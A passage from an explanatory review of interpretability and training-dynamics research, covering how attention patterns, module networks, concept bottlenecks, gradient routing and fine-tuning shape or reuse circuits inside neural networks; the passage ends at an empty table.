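The opposite experiment removes a part while the network is learning. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words, for instance attending from a verb to its object. This pattern appears abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, during a steep fall in the loss. Shortly afterwards, the model begins to do well on the grammar test that Hu and colleagues used.

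Chen and colleagues controlled the pattern with an extra term in the loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + *λ* · (attention between grammatically connected words)

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss. For each connected pair of words, the extra term takes the largest attention weight between them. A positive *λ* penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. All the weights remained trainable. The baseline was an ordinary BERT, and each version was trained with three random seeds.

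| Treatment | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed throughout | Briefly better than ordinary BERT, then worse | Worse loss, and no sudden gain in grammar |
| Promoted throughout | Better loss | Worse loss |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | | Better at 100,000 steps, but no significant difference after longer training |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training shows that the model's grammatical ability depends on it, which a finished network might not reveal. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the pattern's strength and the model's abilities across ordinary runs with different seeds, so someone who looked only at those finished models could reasonably have concluded that the pattern was a by-product.

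Promoting the grammatical pattern matters most for steering, because it amounts to installing a useful part early. The model improved sooner but ended up worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to competition between strategies. When they suppressed the pattern, the loss showed a separate sudden drop at around 6,000 steps, earlier than any in the ordinary run. They take this as a sign that the pattern normally holds back another strategy, much as a stronger path takes the gradient from a weaker one.

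The gain from brief suppression fits that explanation, since suppression gives the other strategy time to develop before the grammatical pattern appears. The effect depended heavily on timing. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the early improvement gave the worst results, while suppressing the pattern beyond that improvement harmed the model and kept the pattern from recovering for a long time.

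Competition is only one possible reason why promotion did harm. The reward stayed in place throughout training, so it kept pushing the heads towards grammatical neighbours even when attending elsewhere would have lowered the ordinary loss. That alone could explain the worse result, even if the model had not committed to the pattern early. Promoting the pattern for the first few thousand steps and then removing the reward would distinguish between these explanations. If the model still ended up worse, the early pattern itself would be the cause.

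Similarly, the penalty not only removes one part but also changes the gradients of every head that attends to a connected word. Researchers could estimate how much of the damage comes from interfering with attention in general by applying a penalty of the same size to attention between randomly chosen pairs of words.

### Missing controls

The most important comparison missing from this field is between installing a useful part and installing a useless one of the same size. An installed part adds information, but its weights are also larger or better arranged than random ones. Saxe and colleagues found that initializing networks with orthogonal matrices, which contain no information about any task, made them learn as quickly as pretraining did. Extra capacity can also speed up learning. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head to train, every head could learn the task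 alone, but more slowly than the full network of eight. The best head and any one other together learned almost as fast as all eight.

The head clamped at a strength of zero is a useless part in this sense, and Hu and colleagues' random strings are close to one. For the addition model, a suitable control would be to shuffle the weights within each layer, so that their sizes stayed the same but the model could no longer add. A stricter control would be to insert a working model for an unrelated task, which would be just as well organised and transmit signals just as well.

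A fair comparison also includes the training needed to make the part. The 33% saving in the bracket experiment accounts for this, because the total includes the bracket tokens. The step counts for the networks with an installed addition model leave out the 15,000 or more steps it took to train that model. The small model that supplies the embeddings in *Let Me Grok for You* also has to be trained first, though this takes less compute than training the large one.

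Showing that a built-in part steers training toward a particular circuit takes more runs than showing that it speeds training up. Networks with different starting weights often develop different circuits regardless of what is installed, so a difference between two networks is weak evidence of steering. The anti-induction head would suit a larger test because, with two labels, the subtracting circuit sometimes appears without help. Researchers could start one head in the wrong-label pattern and let training change it. Suppose the subtracting circuit then appeared in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 ordinary runs and 4 of 20 runs in which the head started with a useless pattern. That result would show that a part can steer training even when training is free to discard it. If the counts were about equal, the network's change of method in the original experiment would have depended on holding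 the head in place.

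## Whether a built-in module keeps its intended job

If training can change a built-in module or route information around it, the module may not do the job its builder intended. The network can still give correct answers when this happens, so researchers have to check the module's own output. This is easiest when the module is named for its job.

### Modules called "find" and "count"

A neural module network, a design from *Neural Module Networks* (2015), answers a question by assembling small networks into a program. To decide whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of pictures, it runs

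equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The *find* module should give a high probability to every box in the pictures that contains a dog, *filter* should keep the black ones, and *count* should return their number. The sentence is true if the two counts are equal. But the modules usually learn only from whether the final answer is right, and that loss doesn't require *find* to find dogs.

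*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module did the job it was named for. Annotators drew the correct boxes for 536 examples, and the researchers gave the network the correct program for each one. The faithfulness score (F1) combines the share of a module's boxes that were correct with the share of the correct boxes that it found. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that another network had proposed.

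| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible *count* | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* also learns to ignore overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with *find* and *filter* pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network did nearly as well as a similar network without modules, which reached 71.7%, but its modules mostly didn't do their jobs. Its *count* module received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities, so it could locate the objects itself. In one case, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes and *count* still returned the correct number, three. When *count* can only add up probabilities, missing a dog changes the total, and the resulting error trains *find*.

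Modules also received extra information through the words. The language encoder mixes each word with its context, so the representation of "llamas" can include the fact that the sentence is about llamas eating. In one example, *find[llamas]* selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none of them was eating. It found them when the encoder received only the word "llamas".

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about written passages. One version had an extra module that could predict the answer directly from the text, bypassing the others. This raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the modules' error, measured against annotated passages, from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the network used the extra module, the other modules got no training. In a separate comparison, supervising some of the modules' outputs directly lowered the error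 from 11.2 to 6.5 without hurting performance.

Faithful modules did not always generalise better. On pictures, the least faithful network tended to do best on new kinds of program. On text, a network trained on questions about maximums scored 32.3 on questions about minimums, and supervising its modules raised the score to 78.3. The extra supervision may have helped by providing more information about the task, whether or not faithfulness mattered.

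### Extra information in a concept score

A concept bottleneck model seems to offer a firmer guarantee. It first predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the label from those concepts. Training supervises every concept directly. The difficulty is leakage, which occurs when a predicted concept carries information that the concept itself does not contain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

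*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the concept's true value, *Ĉ* the model's representation of it, *Y* the label, and *I* the amount of information that one quantity gives about another.

In this invented example, the concept is "red" and the label is whether the picture contains a circle. The four kinds of picture are equally common.

| Picture | Score for "red" |
|---|---|
| Red, with a circle | 0.9 |
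| Red, without a circle | 0.8 |
| Blue, with a circle | 0.1 |
| Blue, without a circle | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model is right about the colour every time. Colour is unrelated to whether a picture has a circle, so a label predictor given only the colour would be right half the time. But the scores are 0.4 away from the threshold for pictures with circles and 0.3 away for pictures without them, so a label predictor that uses the exact scores can recognise every circle.

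*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect in trained networks, using data in which the concepts gave no information about the label. Models that passed on exact concept scores still classified the data accurately. When they had to pass on yes-or-no answers instead, accuracy fell to about 50%.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that rounding doesn't rule out leakage completely, because the errors in yes-or-no answers can still carry information. If the model wrongly called 10% of the blue pictures red, and those mislabeled pictures all contained circles, then predicting a circle whenever the concept was "red" would be right 55% of the time.

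Wider interfaces leave more room for leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in synthetic tests that the number of dimensions in the features and concepts significantly affected leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that models also tend to leak more when they represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score.

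A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for another design. The second design predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would have done little to improve its predictions. Both figures come from a single training run.

### Modules left to divide the work

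Some networks contain several identical modules and leave training to decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether training divides the work sensibly. In the simplest of their tasks, each example consists of two inputs and the number *c* of a rule, and each rule combines the inputs with its own weights:

*y* = *α*(*c*) · *x*₁ + *β*(*c*) · *x*₂

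There were between 2 and 32 rules and equally many modules, so each module could specialise in one rule. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

- one large network without modules
- modules with a learned selector that saw the whole example
- modules with a learned selector that saw only the rule number
- modules that the researchers had assigned to the rules in advance

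The networks with assigned modules did best in most comparisons. Those with the ordinary learned selector did better than the single large network, but often only slightly. Some modules were hardly used while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Showing the selector only the rule number helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

The networks could have represented the ideal division, since the researchers imposed it in the assigned version, but training failed to find it. One likely reason is that a module that does slightly better early on gets selected more often and therefore learns faster.

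Pressure to specialise may help. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. The groups' activity became correlated with particular classes, with almost no loss of accuracy. But these roles emerge from the competition, so the builder doesn't choose them in advance.

### Branches that specialise by themselves

Modules can also specialise reliably when nobody assigns them a role. The first two layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were divided into two branches so that the network could train on two graphics processors. One branch developed detectors for black-and-white edges and textures, and the other developed detectors for colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same specialisation appears in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other architectures with two early branches,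 and in networks trained on photographs of places.

In an even clearer case, all 30 curve-related features in one layer of InceptionV1 sit in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features were placed at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. The branch has larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves. Voss and colleagues doubt that filter size is the whole explanation, because the matching branch in the previous layer specialises in colour and has no curve detectors.

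They suggest that the two halves of a branch reinforce each other. If the early half happens to contain a few colour features, the later half can use them most easily, which in turn favours more colour features in the early half. This would be composition and amplification at the scale of whole branches.

But the branches may change only where features form. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two layers of unbranched networks and found that colour and black-and-white features already tended to connect to different neurons. They suspect that the branches reveal this existing division, which fits the convergence view.

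### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition offers stronger evidence that architecture can change the mechanism itself. The starting embedding influences which circles a network keeps, but networks can also use the same circle in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two such algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying parts of their embeddings, an operation attention can perform. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which line through the centre it lies on. On a clock face with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, on the opposite side of the same line. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the line identifies their sum modulo 12.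 This method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms score a candidate answer *c* as follows, where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which has no direction. Networks overcome this by combining several circles. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4%, and the complete network gave 100%.

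Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input, from not at all to the normal amount. Low settings produced Pizza networks and high settings produced Clock networks. Wider networks needed a higher setting to become Clock networks, perhaps because their ordinary neurons could do more of the computation. All the networks in this comparison reached 100% accuracy, so they differed in algorithm rather than in success.

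The comparison leaves out networks whose embeddings didn't form circles. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. So the attention setting largely predicts which of the two algorithms a network with circular embeddings uses, but many networks learned other solutions.

### Reserving a region for a topic

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns something, but not how that part does it. A builder labels some of the training data and chooses which parts of the network may learn from it. The whole network still processes every example, but a mask blocks some of the gradients during the backward pass. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used this to make one half of an image encoding represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. Given only the second half,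 a decoder could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for all digits from 0 to 4.

In language models, the reserved region also took in related learning. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and restricted learning about the token "California" to one dimension of the activations in its middle layers. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the researchers had not restricted learning about any of these to that dimension.

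Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They explain that labelled examples create useful features in the reserved region, and that these features are also active on related unlabelled examples. The features reduce the error on those examples, so there is less error left to drive the rest of the network to learn the same thing. The stronger path in the two-path example slows learning in the weaker one in the same way.

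A comparison with a more strictly divided network supports this explanation. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge about forests from a model trained on children's stories, but labelled only some of the forest stories. With gradient routing, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of this knowledge than retraining without the labelled stories. The more strictly divided network had one module for forest stories and another for all other stories, and used only one at a time. Deleting its forest module worked only when every forest story had a label. The forest module was inactive on unlabelled stories, so it couldn't reduce the error on them, and the other module learned them.

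The method also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more data made it worse still. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues reserved a region for 20 words related to virology. Deleting that region at first raised the loss slightly more on ordinary text than on text about dangerous biology. After brief further training, which included two of the biology texts, the loss remained 0.182 higher on the biology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

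In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the separation by blocking updates to the weights themselves. They also switched the reserved part off for some ordinary text, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated this part. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, all of them small.

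They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology to regain its former level, compared with 13 million after a conventional method of removing knowledge from a finished model. Models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million to 92 million. The deletion was therefore about as thorough as leaving the articles out, but the model learned general text 6% more slowly.

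*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Training on dangerous material updates only the routers and a set of removable experts, while the parameters shared by all tokens stay frozen. The separation isn't complete, because the routers learn from both dangerous and other data.

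### Why some parts keep their jobs

The successful cases differ from the others in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. Their requirements are also looser. Nobody had assigned AlexNet's branches a function, and gradient routing fixes the topic of a region but not the circuit inside it, whereas a *find* module has to perform a particular operation.

| Case | What directs the part towards its job | Route around it | Result |
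|---|---|---|---|
| *Find* with a flexible *count* | The final answer only | *Count* sees the image features | *Find* mostly fails at its job |
| *Find* with a restricted *count* and pretraining | Labelled objects | Much narrower | More faithful, still far from perfect |
| Concept with an exact score | Labels for the concept | Small differences in the score | Correct concept, extra information |
| Identical modules | The final answer only | Any module can learn any rule | Uneven use, poor specialisation |
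| Region reserved by gradient routing | Labels that decide where updates go | Blocked for labelled data | Related learning collects there |

Freezing a part preserves what it computes, but not how the network uses it. Csordás and colleagues' networks made little use of frozen layers that suited the next task. A frozen concept predictor that gives scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would also keep leaking extra information, because later layers can learn to use the difference. But the *find* module became more faithful while its weights remained trainable, so freezing isn't necessary for improvement.

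Supervising a module directly helps it keep its intended job but can't rule out its taking on others. Pretraining improved the *find* module, but concept models leak information beyond the concepts even though training supervises every concept. A narrow interface partly prevents this by limiting what can pass through, and removing bypasses makes the network more likely to use the module. The experiments on module networks are the best evidence for this, because they changed the *count* module and the supervision separately on the same task.

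A builder could force the circle network to use installed curve detectors by freezing them, rounding their outputs and giving the circle neurons no other input. But if recognising some circles required information that the curve detectors discard, the network would fail on those circles. The text network showed the same trade-off, since it performed better with the shortcut but its modules were less faithful.

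### Small circuits without assigned functions

Training can also restrict the form of every circuit without specifying what any of them should do. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on text. Disabling a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

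*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true in ordinary models. But sparsity doesn't determine which explanation a weight will have. A sparse circle network could satisfy the constraint by using curve neurons or by building a small detector directly from edges.

Sparsity could still make an installed part easier to check. If the circle circuit in an ordinary network had 1,600 connections, the same 16-fold reduction would leave 100 to trace back to the curve detectors.

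## What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already contains circuits. Researchers usually still have the original model, so they can check whether a part existed before fine-tuning. Finding out what the part did is harder if the model learned from ordinary text, so the clearest evidence comes from models whose original abilities the researchers chose.

### Counting a different letter

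In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues wrote some of these abilities by hand as programs, which a tool called Tracr turned into transformer weights. Other models learned their abilities from strings generated by an artificial grammar.

In one task, the original model counted the letter *a* in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count *b* instead. The researchers could make every fine-tuning string contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could then build a counter for *b*, or it could keep the old counter and add one. Jain and colleagues call such an added step a wrapper. If *f* is the old ability and *g* the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

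*g*(*f*(*x*))

For the string *aabbb*, the old counter gives 2 and the wrapper adds 1 to get the correct answer, 3. For *aaab*, the same method gives 4, although the string has only one *b*. Testing a model on strings without the fixed difference therefore shows which method it has learned.

The outcome depended on pretraining. When only one in 1,000 pretraining questions about counting was about *b*, the fine-tuned models generally did well only on strings with the fixed difference. When 30% were about *b*, the models learned to count it properly as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't allow the shortcut, even if most did.

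In the models that used the shortcut, the old counter still worked. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count *a* and made them worse at counting *b*. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. This meets the definition of reuse, because the old counter existed first and kept its function, and the models' errors show that their new answers depended on it.

The experiment by Jain and colleagues also comes close to steering training, since a hand-written part led the model to a particular method. But they had arranged the data so that this part offered a shortcut. A useful control would be a compiled model that counts an unrelated letter. If it learned to count *b* properly from the same strings, that would mean the *a* counter led the original model to the shortcut.

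Small training steps may also help explain why fine-tuning produces wrappers. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, as is common in practice. At the lower rate, the compiled models kept attending to *a* after fine-tuning. At the higher rate, this attention pattern changed, but only if the data contained no shortcut.

To test whether fine-tuning had erased an ability or only hidden it, the researchers trained the models on the original task again. Models already trained extensively to count *b* relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had used the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, and a comparison model that had originally learned only to count *b* needed 4,500 and a higher learning rate. Because the shortcut models needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model, the results of removing neurons are better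 evidence that the old counter survived.

Jain and colleagues found a similar result in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in the first 30 steps of retraining. In a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining, it rose from 12% to only 31%. Almost all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from small samples. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose could remove a safety wrapper in the same way.

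### Features that are easy to extract

Probes find detailed grammatical information in pretrained language models, but after fine-tuning, the models often rely on crude shortcuts. The choice between counting *b* and adding one to the old count is an instance of this wider puzzle.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether two quantities predict which features a fine-tuned model will use: how easily a probe can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. They report that extractability predicts when models rely on shortcuts.

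Suppose a model has to learn which sentences are grammatical, and 95% of the grammatical sentences in its data are short. Length is easy to extract. If subject-verb agreement is much harder to extract, the model will probably use length until it sees many more sentences for which length gives the wrong answer. If pretraining has made agreement as easy to extract as length, a few such sentences may be enough for the model to switch to agreement.

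Jain and colleagues varied both quantities in their counting task. They made the count of *b* easier to extract by including more pretraining questions about it, and they strengthened the evidence against the shortcut by including more strings without the fixed difference. When researchers compare features in finished models, the features that are easy to extract may simply be easy to learn from scratch. Jain and colleagues' result also answers this objection, because they set the proportions themselves.

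These results fit the earlier account of gradients in chains, but extractability only indicates which features the next layer could easily learn to use. The network may not yet have a component for such a feature, as Olah's "dog detector" example illustrates.

### The same heads before and after

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for reuse in Llama-7B, a larger language model that nobody had designed for the purpose, by comparing it with three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

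In the original model, 72 attention heads could do this task as accurately as the full model. Some find the right object's position in the list, others pass this position on, and a final group retrieves the object there. To check this, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt with different boxes and objects. When the question in that prompt was about the third box, the model named the third object in the original prompt's list.

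Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, with all its weights updated.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
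|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less. In the models trained on arithmetic, the old circuit recovered 88% to 89% of the full accuracy. But the original model's 66% accuracy was already 80% of the 82% reached after arithmetic training, so the old heads alone account for only six or seven of the 16 percentage points that training added.

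A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the existing mechanism and added heads to it, rather than building a new one.

The researchers also copied the outputs of selected heads from a fine-tuned model into the original while both processed the same prompt. Copying the final group's outputs raised the original's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Those outputs already reflect the work of the earlier heads, so this result doesn't show that the final group had improved most. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably, so part of the improvement comes before the last step.

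The original model's ability to use these activations at all is more informative, since Singh and colleagues' second layers learned slowly when paired with first layers from other networks. Fine-tuning apparently does little to change the directions the heads use to exchange information.

### Old heads with new connections

Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well, so fine-tuning could improve a circuit that already worked. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies arithmetic tasks that the original models did badly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to about 92% on continuing number sequences.

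They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. At each checkpoint, they kept the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the answer as the circuit. Between checkpoints, the proportion of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the proportion of nodes that did. The early layers hardly changed, and most new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers.

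This is roughly what one would expect if training combined existing parts in new ways. But the counting method probably favours that result, because a node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If training replaces nine of a head's ten edges, 90% of those edges have changed, but the head still counts as unchanged. Repeating the search on a single checkpoint with different examples each time would show how much the edges vary without any training.

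It is also unclear whether the old nodes did useful arithmetic before fine-tuning. A circuit taken from a model with 18% accuracy counts as faithful if it reproduces that model's mostly wrong answers. Finding the same heads in the later circuit therefore doesn't show that they did a similar job before.

In LoRA, larger added matrices give a layer more freedom to change. Wang and colleagues assigned larger matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run. The model then got 82.7% of the sums and differences right, compared with 77.5% when five random layers received the larger matrices. The layers whose edges change most therefore seem to be the ones that most need to change.

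They also tried two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45. The original model solved 0.9% of these. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. Of the 100 most important edges in each, 69 were the same. But the two circuits they merged already shared 51 with each other, so much of the overlap may come from processing numbers in general. A fairer comparison would merge two circuits that the two-step problems don't need.

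### A direction that only the fine-tuned model acts on

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they often backtrack by writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtracks, but Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from, does not. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a precursor of this behaviour in the original model.

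They ran both models on the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, they averaged the activations from passages shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over comparable passages. They then added the resulting direction to a model's activations while it wrote. Passages that began about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking worked best.

The direction from the original model made the reasoning model backtrack much more, and it was about as effective as the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction had this effect in the original model. Their cosine similarity was about 0.74. Identical directions would score 1, and random directions in such a large space would score close to 0. The direction from the original model didn't simply raise the score of words such as "Wait".

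Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. This would be composition, since the new circuit takes the older representation as its input. In contrast, the heads that Prakash and colleagues studied already did the task before fine-tuning.

But nobody knows what the direction represents. The original model was processing text written by a model that backtracks, so the direction might represent a prediction that "Wait" is likely to follow. It may not represent the same thing when the original model writes its own solutions. The direction is also active in many passages without backtracking, and some backtracking happens without it. Random noise also produced some additional "Wait"s, though fewer than the direction did.

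Adding the direction can trigger backtracking, but the model reuses the direction only if its ordinary backtracking depends on it. Researchers could test this by removing the direction and measuring how often the model still backtracks. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and present their result as proof that such representations can exist, not as a full explanation.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) found a broader change in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper uses a model's activations to sort the stages of a written solution into a few recurring states. Fine-tuned models moved between these states in a more differentiated way than the originals, which the paper describes as a global reorganisation. But transplanting the fine-tuned models' dynamics into the originals improved their performance on difficult problems. The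 original models could apparently use the reorganised activity, just as Llama-7B could use activations from its fine-tuned versions.

### Habits that a reward can strengthen

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A strategy that never appears can't earn a reward. As a simple case, suppose a model uses a useful strategy with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), where *θ* is a trainable number, and otherwise uses a useless one. If the useful strategy always earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, the expected reward is *p*, and its slope is

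d*p*/d*θ* = *p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.2 the slope is 0.16, and at *p* = 0.001 it is about 0.001, which is roughly 160 times smaller. A rare strategy therefore grows slowly, like a chain with weak links. Practical algorithms rescale the updates, but the strategy still has to appear before training can reward it.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

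Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's habits directly. They first fine-tuned it on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

With solutions that included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen. The controls rule out two simpler explanations:

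- Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the prepared solutions contained no reasoning, or only placeholder tokens that made them equally long. Longer answers alone therefore didn't help.
- Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama hadn't merely learned the answers from them.

When the prepared solutions showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two became rarer. Continued pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for showing these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

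The placeholder text provides a useless installed part for comparison, which most experiments with built-in components lack. Installing a habit changed what later training achieved, compared with installing the placeholder text. But a habit is a pattern in the written solutions, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't look for the circuits behind it. The examples may have given Llama something new or connected parts it already had, as fine-tuning seems to have done in Ward and colleagues' model.

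### Putting known skills together

Some critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes existing strategies more frequent. If so, it couldn't produce an ability the original model lacked. They cite pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning shrinks as *k* grows. For instance, a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500.

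Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models can nevertheless acquire new skills. They invented string-transforming functions that couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and trained the model to apply each one separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to apply new combinations, including chains of more than two. The skill also transferred to another task if the model could already perform that task's basic operations.

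Yuan and colleagues found that the training had to include combinations of functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at those but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k result holds only for tasks that the original model already does reasonably well on.

*Select and Improve*, a 2026 study of training for reasoning, used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if earlier supervised training had included some two-problem chains. Without them, it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the problems separately.

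The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Chain length is one possible explanation. Suppose a model solves every part correctly but passes an answer on to the next part only 5% of the time. It would complete a two-part chain in 5% of attempts, a three-part chain in 0.25%, and a five-part chain about once in 160,000. Two-function combinations would therefore provide a training signal, much as the lower terms of a staircase do, while longer chains would provide almost none.

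Passing one function's output to another can also be treated as a separate skill. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) takes this approach with 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions, adding ten ways of routing inputs to them. On this view, a model that can compute *f* and *g* separately may still lack a skill it needs to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)).

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually still couldn't solve problems that required two skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with four billion parameters learned to combine programming skills at which it had almost always failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge existing modules without inventing new reasoning steps. In both studies, success stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively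 new approach.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Training on composed tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills taught composition less reliably.

| Skills before reinforcement learning | Practice with reinforcement learning | Effect on composed problems |
|---|---|---|
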